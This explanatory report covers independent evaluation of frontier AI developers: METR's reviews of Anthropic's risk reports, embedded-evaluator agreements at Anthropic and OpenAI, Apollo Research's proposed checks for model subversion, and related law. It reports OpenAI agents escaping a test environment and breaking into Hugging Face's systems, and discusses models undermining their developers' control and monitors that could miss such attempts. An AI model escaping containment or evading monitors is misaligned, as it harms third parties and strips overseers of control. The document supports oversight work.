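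Anthropic gave METR an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for signs of faster research, the survey questions, and details of its follow-up with participants. METR also drew on its work for the earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). For that review, Anthropic had supplied an unredacted report with five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions.

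The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The results would have looked the same whether every participant had put the chance at 40% or at 0.1%. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

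Five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR treated this as a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented the evidence, but it removed the criticism from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. Someone who read only the public report could not have found the error. But METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it could not check whether anyone had felt pressured to change an answer, though it had no reason to think anyone had.

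METR also found a gap in the reasoning. Evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace a researcher would not rule out a dangerous speed-up in research. That could happen without full automation if people chose the direction while AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on that evidence. METR was persuaded partly by its own tests, and partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The confidential material helped but was not enough by itself. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use such reviews to decide whether to release a model, because evidence from months of public use is available only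 after release.

Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review, and METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything. Anthropic redacted nothing. Because the review process was still a pilot, Anthropic also had the right to block publication. METR was free to say throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would probably have noticed if no review had appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

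Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a wider exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited text of their reasoning). Each also provided unpublished information about what the models could do and how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR included a statement about redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

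### When the company redacts most of the key evidence

In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. This is an absence claim, that a speed-up of a stated size has not happened. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

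A public statement can be accurate and still give readers a firmer impression than the private record supports. Only someone who has seen both can point this out, and comparing them is probably the most useful thing confidential reviewers do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

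METR also measured the acceleration for itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

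After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to redact any unpublished information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing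 what they covered.

This is much better than a silent redaction, because readers know roughly how much of the argument is missing. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't find out whether other experts would have interpreted it the same way. A drug company that buys an ingredient covered by a drug master file also depends on the FDA's reading of a confidential document, but the FDA can refuse to approve the drug, whereas METR can only publish its opinion.

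### From pledges to embedded staff

*Embedded evaluators* are outside assessors with access comparable to an employee's to an AI company's internal systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about.

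The second case followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff from METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

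In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators whether or not its competitors did the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Anthropic's first partner in embedded evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 18 September, said that both firms expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. It acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic would pay its own evaluator while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Aircraft manufacturers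 likewise pay the engineers who make findings for the FAA, but the FAA vets and supervises those engineers, whereas no public body does this for Accenture's evaluators.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it would let evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. It was also working with SecureBio, another evaluator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*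 (2026) reports that the company cannot veto publication, whereas it could have vetoed METR's review earlier in the year.

OpenAI moved more slowly. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company published principles for outside assessors, including that they give it time to fix problems before publishing them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

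### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as offering assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can sample saved copies of the model and examine records of what the model did in training, and it sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. It will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but also plans to publish some findings.

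Apollo Research writes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Transluce details the terms of its own agreement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these two agreements with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Anthropic has promised a continuing arrangement | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
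| Access | Described by Anthropic as employee-like | Selected models, training data, test results and records of corrections during training | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety-case documents |
| Company's control over publication | Can require certain redactions, but has no veto | Can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can ask for redactions of unpublished information, and no results on internal-only models may appear |
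| What the evaluator may say about limits | METR's November assessment disclosed redactions and their importance | How redactions affect its conclusions, and which questions it could not assess | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions |

Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee, which has authority over the company, will also receive the full findings, including the parts withheld from the public.

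The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in the table. Transluce will test at least one such model, and companies use their newest models internally before anyone outside has tried them. If Transluce found that a released model behaved well and an internal one did not, its public report could cover only the released one.

Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's explanation of an unusual rule that bars it from publishing what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but an employee's warning may be hard to prove in any other way.

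### Complaints about access, and OpenAI's reply

Transluce says that its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers the four assessors good choices, but he thinks the programme as a whole falls short of what Altman promised in September. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

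NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports more specific complaints. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly abandon. Korbak knew how such visits worked because he had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, but he also had a dispute with his former employer.

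OpenAI replied that it was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. It said that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. There is also a reasonable case for narrow access, because people working on site will come across trade secrets unrelated to their assessment, as Charnock and colleagues accept. But they suggest supervising evaluators, separating them from unrelated work and making them wait before joining a competitor. These measures would protect secrets without stopping employees from talking to evaluators.

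The rule about conversations is harder to defend. Boeing engineers' concerns about MCAS never reached the FAA, and an OpenAI employee with a similar worry might not raise it with Apollo if OpenAI had to know about the conversation first.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, had set out five conditions in September:

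- Evaluators are independent, keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the company.
- Several organisations with different expertise take part, and can say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, subject only to a time-limited redaction process that protects a few critical interests, such as security and privacy.
- The company cannot retaliate against them for unwelcome findings, and their funding does not depend on pleasing it.
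- Their access matches that of highly privileged employees who do similar work.

OpenAI does well on the second condition because it chose four organisations with different specialities. Its agreement with Transluce does not meet the fifth, and the ban on results about internal-only models is hard to reconcile with the third. Anthropic comes closer on access, but it could redact any unpublished information from METR's November assessment, which is a broader right than the letter allows. Accenture may struggle to meet the first condition because it makes its money by helping businesses use AI.

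Charnock and colleagues go further and propose continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. A company that refused a request for information would have to tell the evaluator why. They consider a six-week visit a stopgap at best, because the company may be using a different model by the time the report appears.

### Testing what the company says about its models

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) fairly summarizes the remaining difficulty. Access gives an evaluator the opportunity to collect evidence, but readers still need to know what claim that evidence was meant to test. If METR had simply been asked to look around, nobody could have said what result would count against Anthropic.

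Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify safety claims that the developer has stated. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it lists four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make with confidence. They concern *subversion*, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors:

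1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, somebody would detect it.

Apollo will assess these four claims at OpenAI. The first depends mostly on training records, the second on product tests, and the third on usage logs. The fourth matters most because the evidence for the others is weak without it.

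Suppose a company's agents produce a million logs in a month and Apollo's staff read 3,000 of them, chosen at random, without finding any subversion. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that no more than about one log in 1,000 contains an attempt. As many as 1,000 logs could still contain one, so the sample can't show that the agents never attempted subversion. To support the third claim, the company needs an automated monitor that checks every log, and the evaluators need to know how often the monitor misses an attempt. They could test it by planting 300 fake attempts. If the monitor caught them all, they could be 95% confident that it misses less than about 1% of attempts of that kind. A real attempt might be better disguised, so the evaluators would have to argue that their fakes were realistic.

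Outside evaluators need a good deal of access to do this work. In an early example, METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and exposed weaknesses in a safeguard that Anthropic was already using. Stated claims also make it easier to interpret a company's refusal to give access. If Apollo reports that it could not assess the third claim because OpenAI withheld some logs, readers know which part of the safety argument lacks independent support.

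However, a developer might list only claims it expects evaluators to confirm. DeepMind's reviewers found routes to harm that were missing from its safety case, and an evaluator limited to the listed claims might never look for such routes. Evaluators therefore need some time to investigate issues outside those claims.

### What the law requires

Most of these arrangements are voluntary, but lawmakers have begun to ask for outside evaluation. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Charnock and colleagues, the code's chapter on safety and security requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. It allows exceptions, for instance if a company searches early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Act's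 duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and under the original timetable the European Commission could start enforcing them a year later.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It does not require an outside audit. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers.

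Illinois' SB 315, from 2026, goes further. As Charnock and colleagues quote it, the bill would require a large developer to publish a similar framework and to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of its compliance with that section. This would give outsiders a regular role that does not depend on the company's goodwill. But because the audit covers compliance, an auditor could confirm that a company had published its framework and met its other duties under the section without finding out whether its latest model can help someone make a weapon. Haddon-Cave made much the same criticism of the people who audited military safety cases.
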